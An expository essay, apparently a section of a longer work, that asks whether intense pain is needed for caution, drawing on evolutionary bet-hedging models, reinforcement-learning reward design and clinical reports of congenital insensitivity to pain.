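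The argument also gives a clearer reason for limits on when pleasure occurs than for limits on how intense it can be. Selection could stop animals from exploiting a pleasure by making it brief or tying it closely to real success, without lowering its peak intensity. Christiano thinks people may eventually be able to create experiences as good as the worst ones are bad, because the defences against such exploitation only had to work on the animals of the past. He also accepts that the worst things that can quickly happen to an animal harm it more than the best things help it, but he considers his own explanation at least as important as this difference.

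A reader of Christiano's post argued that if strong and extreme pain produce equal avoidance, selection would not favour strong pain over extreme pain. It might even favour extreme pain, because tolerance varies and a very intense signal would move even the least sensitive individual. Another reader replied that pain can become disabling, and that an animal that freezes or thrashes about is less likely to escape, so beyond some level more pain should be harmful. The first reader suspected that no simple change would cap extreme pain without also weakening the response to lesser pain.

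Nesse and Schulkin note that endorphins, the body's own opioids, lower sensitivity to pain in severe danger, when an animal must act despite its injuries. This supports the reply, at least for injuries that an animal might survive. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that pain simply rises with what an animal stands to lose, since the threat to its future offspring is greatest at these moments. The first reader's argument is more convincing where escape is impossible, as with the fatal burns that Tomasik discusses.

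### A scale with a limited number of levels

Economists have asked how feelings should be arranged if an animal can distinguish only a limited number of levels. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, model happiness as a measuring tool for ranking actions. The best tool measures success relative to a reference point, which shifts as the individual's prospects change. Happiness therefore fluctuates but keeps returning to its long-term average. The economics writer Collins, in *The evolution of happiness*, describes the model as addressing what happens when the capacity for happiness is constrained.

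Suppose outcomes range in value from 0 (death) to 100, and an animal can tell apart ten levels of feeling. Most of its choices are between outcomes worth 40 to 60. If the levels are evenly spaced, each covers 10 points, so outcomes worth 42 and 48 feel the same and the animal picks between them at random. If eight of the ten levels cover the range from 40 to 60, each covers 2.5 points and the animal can tell the two outcomes apart. But only two levels remain for everything else, and if one of them covers all outcomes below 40, death feels no worse than an outcome worth 39.

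If only the frequency of decisions mattered, rare and fatal events would therefore get very little of the scale. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, adds that the best scale rises most steeply where animals must choose often and mistakes severely reduce their fitness. A rough way to combine these factors is to multiply the number of choices by the offspring at stake in each. A choice that an animal makes 1,000 times, with 0.001 offspring at stake each time, then has the same weight as a single choice on which one offspring depends. If only one animal in ten ever faces that single choice, its weight falls to 0.1. A fatal risk can therefore take up a large part of the scale if it is common and serious enough, but its finality adds no further weight.

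A steep scale is also useful only while the animal still has a choice. A goat benefits from feeling a sharp difference between standing two metres from a cliff and standing at the edge, but once it is falling, it gains nothing from distinguishing degrees of horror. These models therefore predict strong feelings on the approach to a fatal event, but make no prediction about feelings during the event itself.

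The goat has to inherit this feeling because it cannot learn from a fatal fall. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate the general point with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each once and then commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, will commit to B a third of the time. An individual born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. Selection formed that preference from the results of choices made over many generations, including fatal ones.

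Robson and Robalino also stress that all brain activity is noisy, so an animal sometimes acts on the weaker of two signals. Because of this noise, the intensity of the signals matters as well as their ranking. An animal eating beside a fire, for example, needs the pain of the heat to exceed the pleasure of the food by a safe margin. Suppose each signal varies at random around its average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the pain exceeds the pleasure by 2 units on average, the animal makes the wrong choice about 8% of the time. The error rate falls to about 0.2% with a margin of 4 units, and to about one in 90,000 with a margin of 6.

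This is a good reason for pain to be stronger than ranking alone requires, and strongest where a mistake is deadly. But the margin grows much more slowly than the stakes. If a mistake becomes a thousand times as harmful, the animal can keep its expected loss the same by raising the margin from 2 units to about 5.3. If noise increases in proportion to the signal, as the Weber–Fechner law might suggest, making both signals stronger doesn't change the error rate. Robson and Robalino also identify these signals with pleasure and pain only tentatively, and are more confident that the brain contains such signals.

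## Whether one animal's death counts as a zero

A goat that falls off a cliff loses every kid it could still have had, but its death makes its genotype's geometric mean fitness zero only if no other carrier leaves offspring in that generation. The first view can therefore use the mathematics of irrecoverable loss only where there is a real risk that no carrier will leave offspring.

A correlated risk strikes all or many carriers in the same generation, as a drought does. An independent risk strikes carriers separately, as when one animal meets one predator.

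### A thousand carriers

Suppose a genotype has 1,000 carriers. Each has a 1% chance of dying before it breeds, and otherwise it leaves 2 offspring. Crowding then reduces the offspring to 1,000 before the next year. If the deaths are independent, about 10 carriers die early in a typical year and the other 990 leave 1,980 offspring, so the growth factor before crowding is 1.98. The probability that all 1,000 die early in the same year is $0.01^{1000}$, or $10^{-2000}$.

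Now suppose that all 1,000 die together in one year out of 100, and none die early in the other 99. Each carrier still runs a 1% risk, and the arithmetic mean is still 1.98, but the geometric mean is 0. The table adds three patterns between these extremes, all with the same 1% risk to each carrier.

| How the early deaths occur | Growth factor | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
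| Each carrier separately | 1.97 to 1.99 in over 90% of years | 1.98 | 1.980 |
| In burrows of 10 that live or die together | 1.96 to 2 in over 90% of years | 1.98 | 1.980 |
| 0.5% of carriers in half the years, 1.5% in the rest | 1.99 or 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.980 |
| 11% of carriers in one year in 11, none in the rest | 1.78 or 2 | 1.98 | 1.979 |
| All carriers in one year in 100 | 0 or 2 | 1.98 | 0 |

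The geometric mean barely changes unless most of the carriers die in a single year. Predators, falls and infected wounds usually kill a few at a time, even when predators are three times as deadly as normal. Droughts, epidemics and severe winters can kill most carriers at once.

If the intensity of bad feelings followed geometric mean fitness, a 1% risk of dying in a drought that kills the whole population should feel far worse than a 1% risk of dying from a snakebite. Few people who write about pain seem to have this in mind, since their usual examples are burns, bites and wounds, which mostly happen to one animal at a time.

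### How far carriers share a risk

Let $R$ be the average number of offspring per carrier in one generation, and let $N$ be the number of carriers. The variance of $R$ from one generation to the next is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right].$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one carrier's number of offspring, which is 0.0396 in the example, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the offspring numbers of two carriers in the same generation. The correlation is 0 if their luck is independent, and 1 if all carriers always do equally well or badly.

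An equivalent formula appears in the appendix to Starrfelt and Kokko's review, and it takes only one step to derive. The variance of the carriers' total number of offspring is the sum of $N$ variances, each equal to $\sigma^2$, and $N(N-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Since $R$ is the total divided by $N$, its variance is this sum divided by $N^2$:

$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right].$$

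As the number of carriers grows, the term $(1-\rho)/N$ shrinks towards zero, but $\rho$ stays the same. Good and bad luck cancel out across many carriers only if each carrier's luck is independent. With 1,000 carriers, a correlation of just 0.01 contributes ten times as much variance as all the independent luck. For the animals in burrows of ten, the correlation is about 0.009, because two carriers chosen at random seldom share a burrow. The variance is ten times as large as it would be if the animals died independently, though still very small.

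The correlation doesn't show whether all of a genotype's carriers can die in the same year. A correlation of about 0.1 can mean that 11% of carriers die in one year out of 11, or that all carriers die in one year out of 1,000 and the other deaths occur separately. The geometric mean is 1.979 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### What natural selection penalises

The geneticist John Gillespie worked out in the 1970s how strongly selection acts against each kind of variation. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, combines his results in one measure of long-term fitness. For genotypes that average close to one surviving offspring, it is

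$$\mu - \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{2} - \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{M},$$

where $\mu$ is the arithmetic mean and $M$ is the size of the whole population, rivals included. If all carriers share the same luck, the penalty is half the variance, however large the population. If their luck is independent, as in Gillespie's paper of 1974, the penalty is the variance divided by the population size. In a population of 1,000, a given amount of variance therefore weighs 500 times as much when carriers share it.

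Starrfelt and Kokko test the advice not to put all your eggs in one basket on a mother who lays two eggs. Each nest has an even chance of flooding, independently of other nests. If she uses one nest, she ends up with 0 or 2 young, with an average of 1 and a variance of 1. If she uses two nests, the average is still 1, but the variance is 0.5. In a population of 1,000, this reduction in variance is worth 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005 offspring. If building the second nest lowers her average by more than that, selection favours using one nest.

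Population size can also reverse the outcome. Shpak, in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, points out that when one genotype has both a higher mean and a higher variance than another, selection favours it in large populations but may not in small ones. Suppose a safe genotype always leaves one offspring, while a risky one averages 1.02 with an independent variance of 4. The risky genotype does better in any population of more than 200.

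Schreiber also applies the combined measure to a variant of the rainfall example with a population of 500. The wet-year specialist does best when the weather is patchy, so that one plant can have a wet year while its neighbour has a dry one. The diversified genotype does best once the correlation between the plants' weather rises above about 0.4, and this threshold is lower in larger populations.

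Starrfelt and Kokko based their model largely on a 1990 paper by the biologists Frank and Slatkin, who made the correlation between individuals central to predicting which genotype wins. The economist Robson applied similar reasoning to choices in 1996. Heller and Nehama (2023) summarise the result in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, writing that all independent risks with the same average produce the same long-run growth in a very large population. Selection therefore favours none of these risks over the others, but it penalises correlated risks.

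In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) give an example in which every individual chooses once between two actions, A and B. In 60% of generations, A leads to 3 offspring and B to none, and in the other 40% it is the reverse. A lineage that always chooses A has only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten generations. A lineage grows fastest if its members choose A 60% of the time. They then average 1.8 offspring in generations that suit A and 1.2 in the others, for a geometric mean of 1.53.

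The best behaviour changes if each individual's conditions vary independently. A large lineage that always chooses A then has a growth factor of 1.8 per generation, compared with 1.56 for one that chooses A 60% of the time. Selection therefore favours always choosing A, even though each animal that does so has a 40% risk of leaving no offspring.

Selection can even favour a genotype that puts each of its carriers in greater danger. Suppose that in each generation, carriers of one genotype each face an independent 5% risk of dying before they breed, while carriers of another face a 1% risk of all dying together. Survivors leave 2 offspring in both cases. An animal that wanted as many offspring as possible would choose the 1% risk, which gives it an average of 1.98 offspring rather than 1.9. But the genotype with the 5% risk eventually prevails, because the other dies out. Brennan and Lo credit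 Robson with the general finding that seeking independent risk can be best for a population even when it is worse for the individual.

### Relative fitness and mixed preferences

Investors dislike variance because of their preferences, but the source of risk aversion in the mathematics of natural selection is less obvious. Orr (2007) addresses this question in *Absolute Fitness, Relative Fitness, and Utility*. Heller and Nehama place Orr's paper in a series that began in 1995, in which individuals maximise relative fitness, meaning their share of all the offspring in their generation.

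Suppose a population of 1,000 produces 1,980 offspring in a normal year and 198 in a drought. Two offspring are about 0.1% of the next generation after a normal year, but about 1% after the drought. Losing an offspring in the drought therefore lowers a genotype's share of the population about ten times as much as gaining one in a normal year raises it. But when a snake kills one animal, the total hardly changes, so an offspring lost to the snake counts about the same as one gained from a good meal. This makes selection close to neutral toward risks that strike individuals independently.

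Even when risks are correlated, a population can grow faster if some of its members take them than if everybody is cautious. In an example from Heller and Nehama, a safe option always gives 1 offspring, while a risky option gives everyone who chooses it 4 offspring in half of all generations and 0.25 in the other half. If all members choose the same option, the geometric mean is 1 either way. If half of them gamble, the average is 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, so the geometric mean is 1.25.

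Heller and Nehama prove that the best mixture contains a range of attitudes to correlated risk. The boldest members value a gamble at its arithmetic mean, which is 2.125 offspring here. The most cautious value it at its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of the outcomes' reciprocals), which is only 0.47.

The same formula applies to gambles that can kill. Suppose the safe option gives 1 offspring, while the risky one gives 4 or none with equal probability, and all who take the risk in a generation share the same fate. The population grows fastest if a third of its members take the risk. The average number of offspring is then 2 when the gamble succeeds and 2/3 when it fails, so the geometric mean is about 1.15, compared with 1 if everyone takes the safe option. Selection can therefore favour a genotype that leads a third of its carriers to take a gamble that kills them all half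 the time. If fear controls such choices, some animals should feel much less of it than others.

### What an animal loses by dying

Shulman's comparison of deadly injury with sex rests on a separate argument, which does apply to one animal's death. An animal that dies loses its residual reproductive value, the offspring it could otherwise expect to have.

A risk $p$ of losing a residual reproductive value $V$ is worth taking for a gain $g$ if

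$$g > pV.$$

Death is a large but finite loss, so an animal that can expect 4 more offspring should accept a 1% risk of death for any gain above 0.04 offspring, and even certain death for a gain of more than 4.

Repeating the risk doesn't change this. Suppose the animal takes a 1% risk 100 times, gains 0.05 offspring each time before the danger strikes, and can have its other 4 offspring only if it survives all 100. It has a 63% chance of dying before it can have those 4. But on average it leaves about 4.6 offspring, compared with 4 if it never takes the risk. If such deaths are independent, a large lineage of these animals grows faster than a lineage of cautious ones, although most of its members die early.

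The rule also predicts that animals with more future offspring to lose should be more cautious, even though death is equally final for all of them. An animal that can expect only half an offspring more should take a 1% risk of death for any gain above 0.005, an eighth of what the animal with 4 to lose should require. Starrfelt and Kokko relate the proverb about a bird in the hand to a similar idea, which the biologist Clark called the asset-protection principle in 1994. On this principle, an animal that already has something valuable may do badly to risk it for something better.

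This is enough to explain much everyday caution. In winter, a small bird has to store enough fat to survive the night, but extra weight makes it easier for predators to catch. Suppose a lean bird starves on the 2% of days when it finds no food, while a fat bird survives those days but has a 0.5% daily risk of being caught because of its weight. The fat bird is safer overall, so storing fat raises its expected number of offspring. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) calls this insurance, to distinguish it from bet-hedging, which lowers arithmetic mean fitness. Observers can't tell from a bird's fat alone whether it is insurance or bet-hedging.

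### When selection favours taking risks

The danger of death can be a reason to gamble. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night. One patch always provides 8 units, and another provides 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both average 8, but the bird will die if it feeds at the steady patch and has an even chance of surviving at the variable one. If each patch provided 3 more units, the steady patch would guarantee survival and the variable one would still kill the bird half the time. Gambling therefore improves the bird's chance of survival when the average is less than it needs, but not when the average is more.

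Biologists call this the energy budget rule. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) reports that experiments on a range of animals, and recently on plants, have largely supported the rule's predictions, though the results are inconsistent.

The same reasoning applies wherever each extra unit of payoff brings more offspring than the last. This can happen when an animal needs a certain amount of food, or a certain rank, to attract a mate at all. If the number of offspring is the square of the payoff, a sure payoff of 2 brings 4 offspring, while an even chance of 1 or 3 brings 1 or 9, an average of 5. The animal should prefer the gamble, unless so many animals with its genotype share the same outcome that the genotype as a whole needs protection.

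Haaland and colleagues simulated the conflict between these two pressures. The safe option always paid 1.8, and the risky one paid 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, an average of 2. Populations had up to 5,000 individuals, and a gene set each individual's probability of choosing the risky option. Individuals made 1, 2, 5 or 10 choices, accumulated the payoffs and then reproduced. The researchers also varied how strongly the risky option's outcomes were correlated between individuals, and ran every combination 100 times for 2,000 seasons.

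When the gamblers' luck was independent or only weakly correlated, the risky option took over, however many choices each individual made. With a single choice per lifetime, half the population left hardly any offspring, but the gene for gambling still spread. Caution evolved when individuals made few choices and their luck was highly correlated. With ten choices, nearly everyone gambled, even when all the gamblers had the same luck.

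The geometric mean explains why more choices favour gambling. If all gamblers share the same luck, the geometric mean of their average payoff per choice is as follows.

| Choices before reproducing | Risky option | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.8 |

A gambler who chooses once has a 50% chance of ending up with almost nothing. One who chooses ten times ends up with almost nothing only if all ten gambles fail, which happens in about one in a thousand lifetimes. Good and bad luck cancel out within one life, much as independent luck cancels out across many carriers.

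In a second version of the model, individuals also differed in energy reserves, and only those running low could gamble. Caution then evolved only when individuals made just one or two choices in a lifetime and both reserves and luck were strongly correlated across individuals. Haaland and colleagues conclude that bet-hedging probably has little influence on how animals forage, because animals make many small decisions about food. They think it may matter more for rare decisions with shared outcomes, such as when to migrate or how many eggs to lay in a year when spring might come late.

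### Small groups, relatives and rare choices

Defenders of the geometric mean can reply that the populations in which feelings evolved were often small. *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations* (Lehmann and Balloux, 2007) suggests that biologists have largely ignored Gillespie's result because they assume natural populations are large. Every new mutation also begins in a single carrier, whose death does count as a zero for its lineage.

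For most new lineages this stage is short. If the first carrier has a 1% chance of dying early and otherwise leaves 2 offspring, and the same is true of all its descendants, the chance that independent deaths eventually wipe out the lineage is about 1.01%. Nearly all of the danger is in the first generation. Chance matters for longer in more ordinary populations, where the average carrier only just replaces itself. In Schreiber's approximation, the probability that a superior new genotype will spread from one carrier through the whole population is inversely proportional to its independent variance, so of two mutations with the same overall advantage, the one with half the variance is twice as likely to succeed. Low variance gives a lineage this advantage even if the lineage later becomes enormous.

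Relatives often share dangers as well as genes. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, argue that when individuals' risks are highly correlated, selection can look as if it were acting on them as a group, even if each behaves independently. If a careless animal leads a predator to a burrow of ten relatives, the genotype may lose the offspring of ten other carriers as well as the animal's own. That is a strong reason for caution near the nest, but the loss is still a finite number of offspring unless the genotype exists only in that burrow.

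The most detailed evidence for the reply comes from Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*. In their simulations, each individual inherits a probability $x$ and gambles once in its life. With probability $x$, it receives a payoff of $1/x$. Otherwise it receives nothing and leaves no offspring. An individual with an $x$ of 0.5 has an even chance of receiving 2 or nothing, and one with an $x$ of 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of receiving 10. The average payoff is 1 for every $x$, so comparing averages gives no reason to prefer any value.

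In populations of 100, the average $x$ after 950 generations was 0.69, while chance alone would have produced 0.5. The preference for safer gambles was weak or absent in populations of 5,000 and 10,000. But it did evolve in a population of more than 16,000 divided into 128 groups of 128, even when half of each group moved elsewhere every generation. Hintze and colleagues connect this with estimates that humans lived in groups of about 150 for much of their history. They suggest that competition for mates was the kind of rare, high-stakes gamble that could have made people risk-averse.

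The preference faded when individuals also received a guaranteed payoff, and when they repeated the gamble several times. The effect of repetition doesn't count much against the reply, because payoffs add up across gambles in these simulations, as in those of Haaland and colleagues, so an individual can fail once and recover. Repetition doesn't make deadly risks safer, because an animal that fails to escape a predator doesn't get another attempt. A hundred encounters that each carry a 1% risk of death amount to one all-or-nothing gamble with a 37% chance of survival.

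The groups had a fixed size, so individuals competed mainly with members of their own group, and successful groups couldn't spread at the expense of others. If groups could spread this way, the preference for safety might be weaker. In *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, Kolodny and Stern (2017) also report that such details of how a population reproduces can have large and unexpected effects on whether risk-taking evolves.

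More importantly, Hintze and colleagues made the average payoffs equal, and dangers to life rarely leave the average unchanged. Suppose an animal leaves one offspring unless it dies first, which happens with probability $p$. Its variance is $p(1-p)$, so by Gillespie's formula its fitness in a group of $M$ is

$$1 - p - \frac{p(1-p)}{M}.$$

The first $p$ is the ordinary loss of expected offspring, and the last term is the extra penalty for variance. In a group of 150, the extra penalty is always less than 1/150 of the ordinary loss. A 1% risk of death, for example, reduces fitness by 0.01 through the ordinary loss and by less than 0.0001 through the penalty. So even in groups as small as those of early humans, independent risks of death reduce fitness almost entirely by reducing expected offspring.

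## Whether caution can be built without strong negative signals

All three views can accept that natural selection favours animals that avoid a risk of death unless the gain is large enough. They disagree about whether this behaviour requires intensely bad feelings or only a milder signal. Researchers who build cautious computer programs face a similar design problem, and they can inspect every number their programs use.

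### One choice with two sets of scores

Suppose an agent, which can be an animal or a program, chooses between two options. The safe option pays 3. The risky option pays 5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise kills the agent. If death scores −20, the average score of the risky option is

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 2.5.$$

This is less than 3, so an agent that maximises its average score plays safe. Now add 20 to every score, so that death scores 0. The safe option is worth 23 and the risky one is worth

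$$0.9 \times 25 + 0.1 \times 0 = 22.5.$$

The agent makes the same choice by the same margin, even though none of the scores is negative. The second set of scores resembles Pearce's proposal to replace suffering with degrees of well-being.

Caution requires a large gap between the scores for the safe payoff and death. The gap must exceed 18 points, nine times the 2 points the agent could gain by gambling. But the safe payoff and death could score 3 and −20, or 23 and 0 if 20 were added to every score, and the agent would make the same choice. Dividing every score by 100 wouldn't change the choice either. An observer can therefore infer something about the relative sizes of the gaps from the choice, but not where zero lies (Grace's missing reference point) or how intense any one signal is. Noise in the brain limits how small the gaps can be, because an animal would often confuse two signals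 that were almost equal.

### Other designs that produce the same caution

A reward that levels off as the payoff rises can also make an agent cautious. Let the reward for a payoff $x$ be $1-e^{-x}$, and treat death as a payoff of 0. The safe option, with a payoff of 3, then has a reward of 0.95. The risky option, with a payoff of 5 and a 10% risk of death, has an average reward of 0.89. Raising the payoff from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04 to the reward, which is too little to make up for the risk of death. A logarithmic reward would rule out any risk of death.

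Another design learns more slowly from good surprises than from bad ones. Many learning programs keep an estimate $V$ of what an option pays, and move it part of the way towards each new outcome. Suppose the estimate moves by a share $\alpha_+$ of the difference when the outcome is better than expected and by a share $\alpha_-$ when it is worse. If the option pays $H$ with probability $p$ and $L$ otherwise, the estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward steps balance:

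$$p\,\alpha_+(H-V) = (1-p)\,\alpha_-(V-L).$$

Solving for $V$ gives the equilibrium value,

$$V = \frac{p\,\alpha_+H + (1-p)\,\alpha_-L}{p\,\alpha_+ + (1-p)\,\alpha_-}.$$

If the two rates are equal, $V$ is the ordinary average, which is 4.5 for an option that pays 5 nine times in ten and 0 the tenth time. If the program learns nine times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones, $V$ falls to 2.5, the same as when death was scored as −20. The program chooses the safe 3 whenever it learns more than six times as fast from bad surprises. An animal can learn this way about a loss that leaves it alive with nothing, but not about its own death.

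A fixed rule can make even this learning unnecessary. For example, an agent could reject any option with more than a 5% chance of death and choose the highest reward among the rest, so death would need no score. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies a related rule for programs that can either act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 and can lose any amount, so the program should abstain when it has too little evidence. Plaut also proves that if every situation is very different from anything the program has data on, it has no safe way to learn where acting would give a positive reward.

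| Design | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Death scores −20 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Every score raised by 20 | 23 | 22.5 |
| Reward levels off, death scores 0 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Bad surprises count nine times as much, total loss scores 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Fixed rule against a 10% risk of death | 3 | Ruled out |

An agent can also rely on someone else's knowledge. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let a program ask a mentor for help when it risks an error it could not undo. They prove that the program's total shortfall and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time, so it gradually learns to do well by itself.

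These designs show that caution doesn't logically require an extreme negative signal, but not which design evolved. Natural selection could only modify the brains that animals already had.

### Shifted rewards during learning

Most of this research belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward signal. Its researchers have a more general version of the trick of adding 20 to every score. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the proof. A designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and adds

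$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Each state's number enters the total once when the agent arrives and leaves it again when the agent moves on. Only the number of the first state remains, so the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. A designer can therefore penalise every step towards a cliff and reward every step away from it, or do neither, without changing which course of action is best.

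Shifting every reward by the same amount can still affect how well a program learns. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) trained programs to protect a simulated computer network. A program earned 1 for a safe network and 0 for a compromised one, minus a constant $c$ in both cases. At first, the choice of $c$ made a large difference to performance. The constant adds up over all future steps to $-c/(1-\gamma)$, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, subtracting 0.5 at each step adds up to −50. Such large values produced large errors, which triggered a safeguard in the software that shrank every update. The paper concluded that the sign of the reward was not the main factor in performance.

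In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a program learned to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. Subtracting 3 from every reward made it try more varied strategies. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Sun and colleagues with a result that helps explain this, which is that shifting every reward acts like changing the program's starting estimates. If the program initially estimates every action's value at 0 and all rewards are negative, each action it tries turns out worse than the untried ones seem, so it keeps switching. But if all rewards are positive, the first action it tries looks best, and it tends to repeat it.

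Negative signals could therefore make a young animal explore more. But genes might achieve the same result by giving it high expectations.

### When the ending scores zero

The equivalence between shifted rewards fails if an episode can end and the ending always scores zero. Suppose an agent receives −1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9. Continuing forever is worth

$$-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - \dots = \frac{-1}{1-0.9} = -10.$$

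Ending the episode is worth 0, so the agent ends it as soon as it can. Adding 2 to each reward turns −1 into +1, so continuing is worth +10 and the agent avoids the ending. The shift changes the behaviour because it applies only to steps the agent takes, not to those it misses by ending early. By contrast, in the choice between 3 and 5, the extra 20 points also applied to death.

Programmers have to decide which endings count as final. *IncentRL* (2026) follows the usual convention of assigning no future value to a true ending, and distinguishes a true ending from a time limit. If a researcher stops a training run after 1,000 steps, the program's estimates should normally still include the rewards that would have followed.

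*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines the same problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but could not run on any computer. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that AIXI dies and observes nothing more. They prove that an agent with such probabilities behaves exactly as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of 0 at every later step.

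They then consider a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If its rewards range from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death as long as some other action is worth more than 0. If its rewards range from −1 to 0, death is the best possible outcome, and the agent seeks it. Designers can remove this effect by representing death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with all the others.

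The result also means that the 20 points in the worked choice can represent the future rewards an agent would lose by dying. An agent that scores death at 0 and considers only the immediate payoffs will gamble, because the risky option is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the safe one is worth 3. If a survivor can also expect future rewards worth 20, the safe option is worth 3 + 20 = 23 and the risky one is worth 0.9 × (5 + 20) = 22.5. The agent then chooses the safe option without any penalty for death. Biologists use the same reasoning when they measure the loss from death by an animal's residual reproductive value.

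If death scores 0, an agent will try to stay alive only if it expects the rest of its life to be worth more than 0 overall. Parts of that life can still be very bad. A step at −5 followed by +1 at every later step is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, so the agent still tries to stay alive.

That animals avoid death does not show that their lives are good on balance, because evolution did not have to set the value of death at 0. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, notes that an agent cannot correct its value for death by experience, so its behaviour depends on the value it starts with. An agent that started with −100 would avoid death even if its life were worth −10. Many animals may not assign death any value, and instead avoid heights, wounds and predators.

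Tomasik also considers the view that a feeling is bad if whoever has it would rather have no experience at all, which would set a natural zero point between good and bad feelings. He objects that this view gives too much importance to whether the length of a life can vary, since he would still feel the difference between pain and pleasure if he knew exactly when he would die.

### Why warnings may need to be strong

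An animal that survives a burn can learn to avoid fire, but no animal can learn from its own death. Surviving can even make an agent wrongly confident that it is safe, as Martin and colleagues prove for AIXI. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its surroundings are safe or that they carry a 1% risk of death at every step. After 300 steps, it will be either dead or more than 95% confident that it is safe, even if the danger is real. It stays wary only of risks it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff.

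Supporters of strong negative signals can therefore argue that warnings must come before the fatal event, and that an animal must not be able to dismiss them just because nothing has gone wrong so far. The writer Gwern develops the second point in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. People plan well enough to pursue distant goals, but their plans are often mistaken. Gwern borrows an idea from the psychologist Morsella, who imagines a mind that enjoys whatever its plan requires, even running across burning sand to reach water. If the water isn't there, this mind has no reason to stop before it is crippled. Pain gives it a reason that doesn't depend on the plan. Someone can still override pain, even to cut off a trapped hand, but it remains a reason to stop for as long as the damage continues.

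Gwern's best evidence comes from the physician Paul Brand, who spent years trying to build a substitute for pain. Brand's team made gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure, to warn people who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and continuing gave them an immediate benefit. When the team added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

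Brand's experience is strong evidence that knowing about damage is not enough to make people avoid it. It is weaker evidence that the signal must be intense, because even the shocks failed once patients could disable them. A mild warning that patients could not turn off might have worked better than a severe one that they could, though Brand's experience does not settle this. Gwern also mentions that people can starve themselves to death but cannot die by refusing to breathe. The body protects breathing partly by overriding the choice to stop, which works regardless of how unpleasant it is to hold one's breath.

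A mild signal can also outweigh a strong temptation if it lasts long enough. After a minute, a pain of −1 per second cancels a mistakenly expected reward of 60 points. That might be soon enough for a badly fitting shoe, but a fire would do terrible damage in that minute. The argument for intense signals is therefore most convincing where damage is fast and the signal has to outweigh a temptation.

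### People who feel no pain

Baumeister and colleagues cite the injuries of people born unable to feel pain. These people have congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of rare inherited disorders. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a Turkish boy whose family noticed his condition at 15 months, when hot liquid burned his face, neck and body, apparently without causing him pain. He later bit himself and knocked his head so hard that he fractured his skull several times. Several of his relatives had the same condition.

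One form of the disorder also prevents sweating. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* cites earlier observations that nearly 20% of children with this form died before the age of three. That figure overstates the danger of not feeling pain, because children who cannot sweat can also die of overheating. Earlier diagnosis and closer supervision have since considerably improved these children's chances of survival.

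People with another form of congenital insensitivity to pain keep some ability to sweat and generally have normal intelligence. According to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Syndrome With Hidrosis in a 17-Year-Old Female*, insensitivity to pain often leads to repeated injuries, fractures and chronic infections, so overheating cannot explain all of the harm. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* reports that bone and joint injuries in children with such sensory loss typically follow minor accidents and go unnoticed because the children don't react to pain normally.

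A case report from Nepal, *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain With Anhidrosis*, explains that patients with the condition cannot feel pain or temperature but can feel touch, vibration and where their limbs are. Some still lose fingers or destroy their joints, so ordinary touch evidently doesn't protect them. This leaves open whether protection would require finding damage unpleasant or only detecting it.

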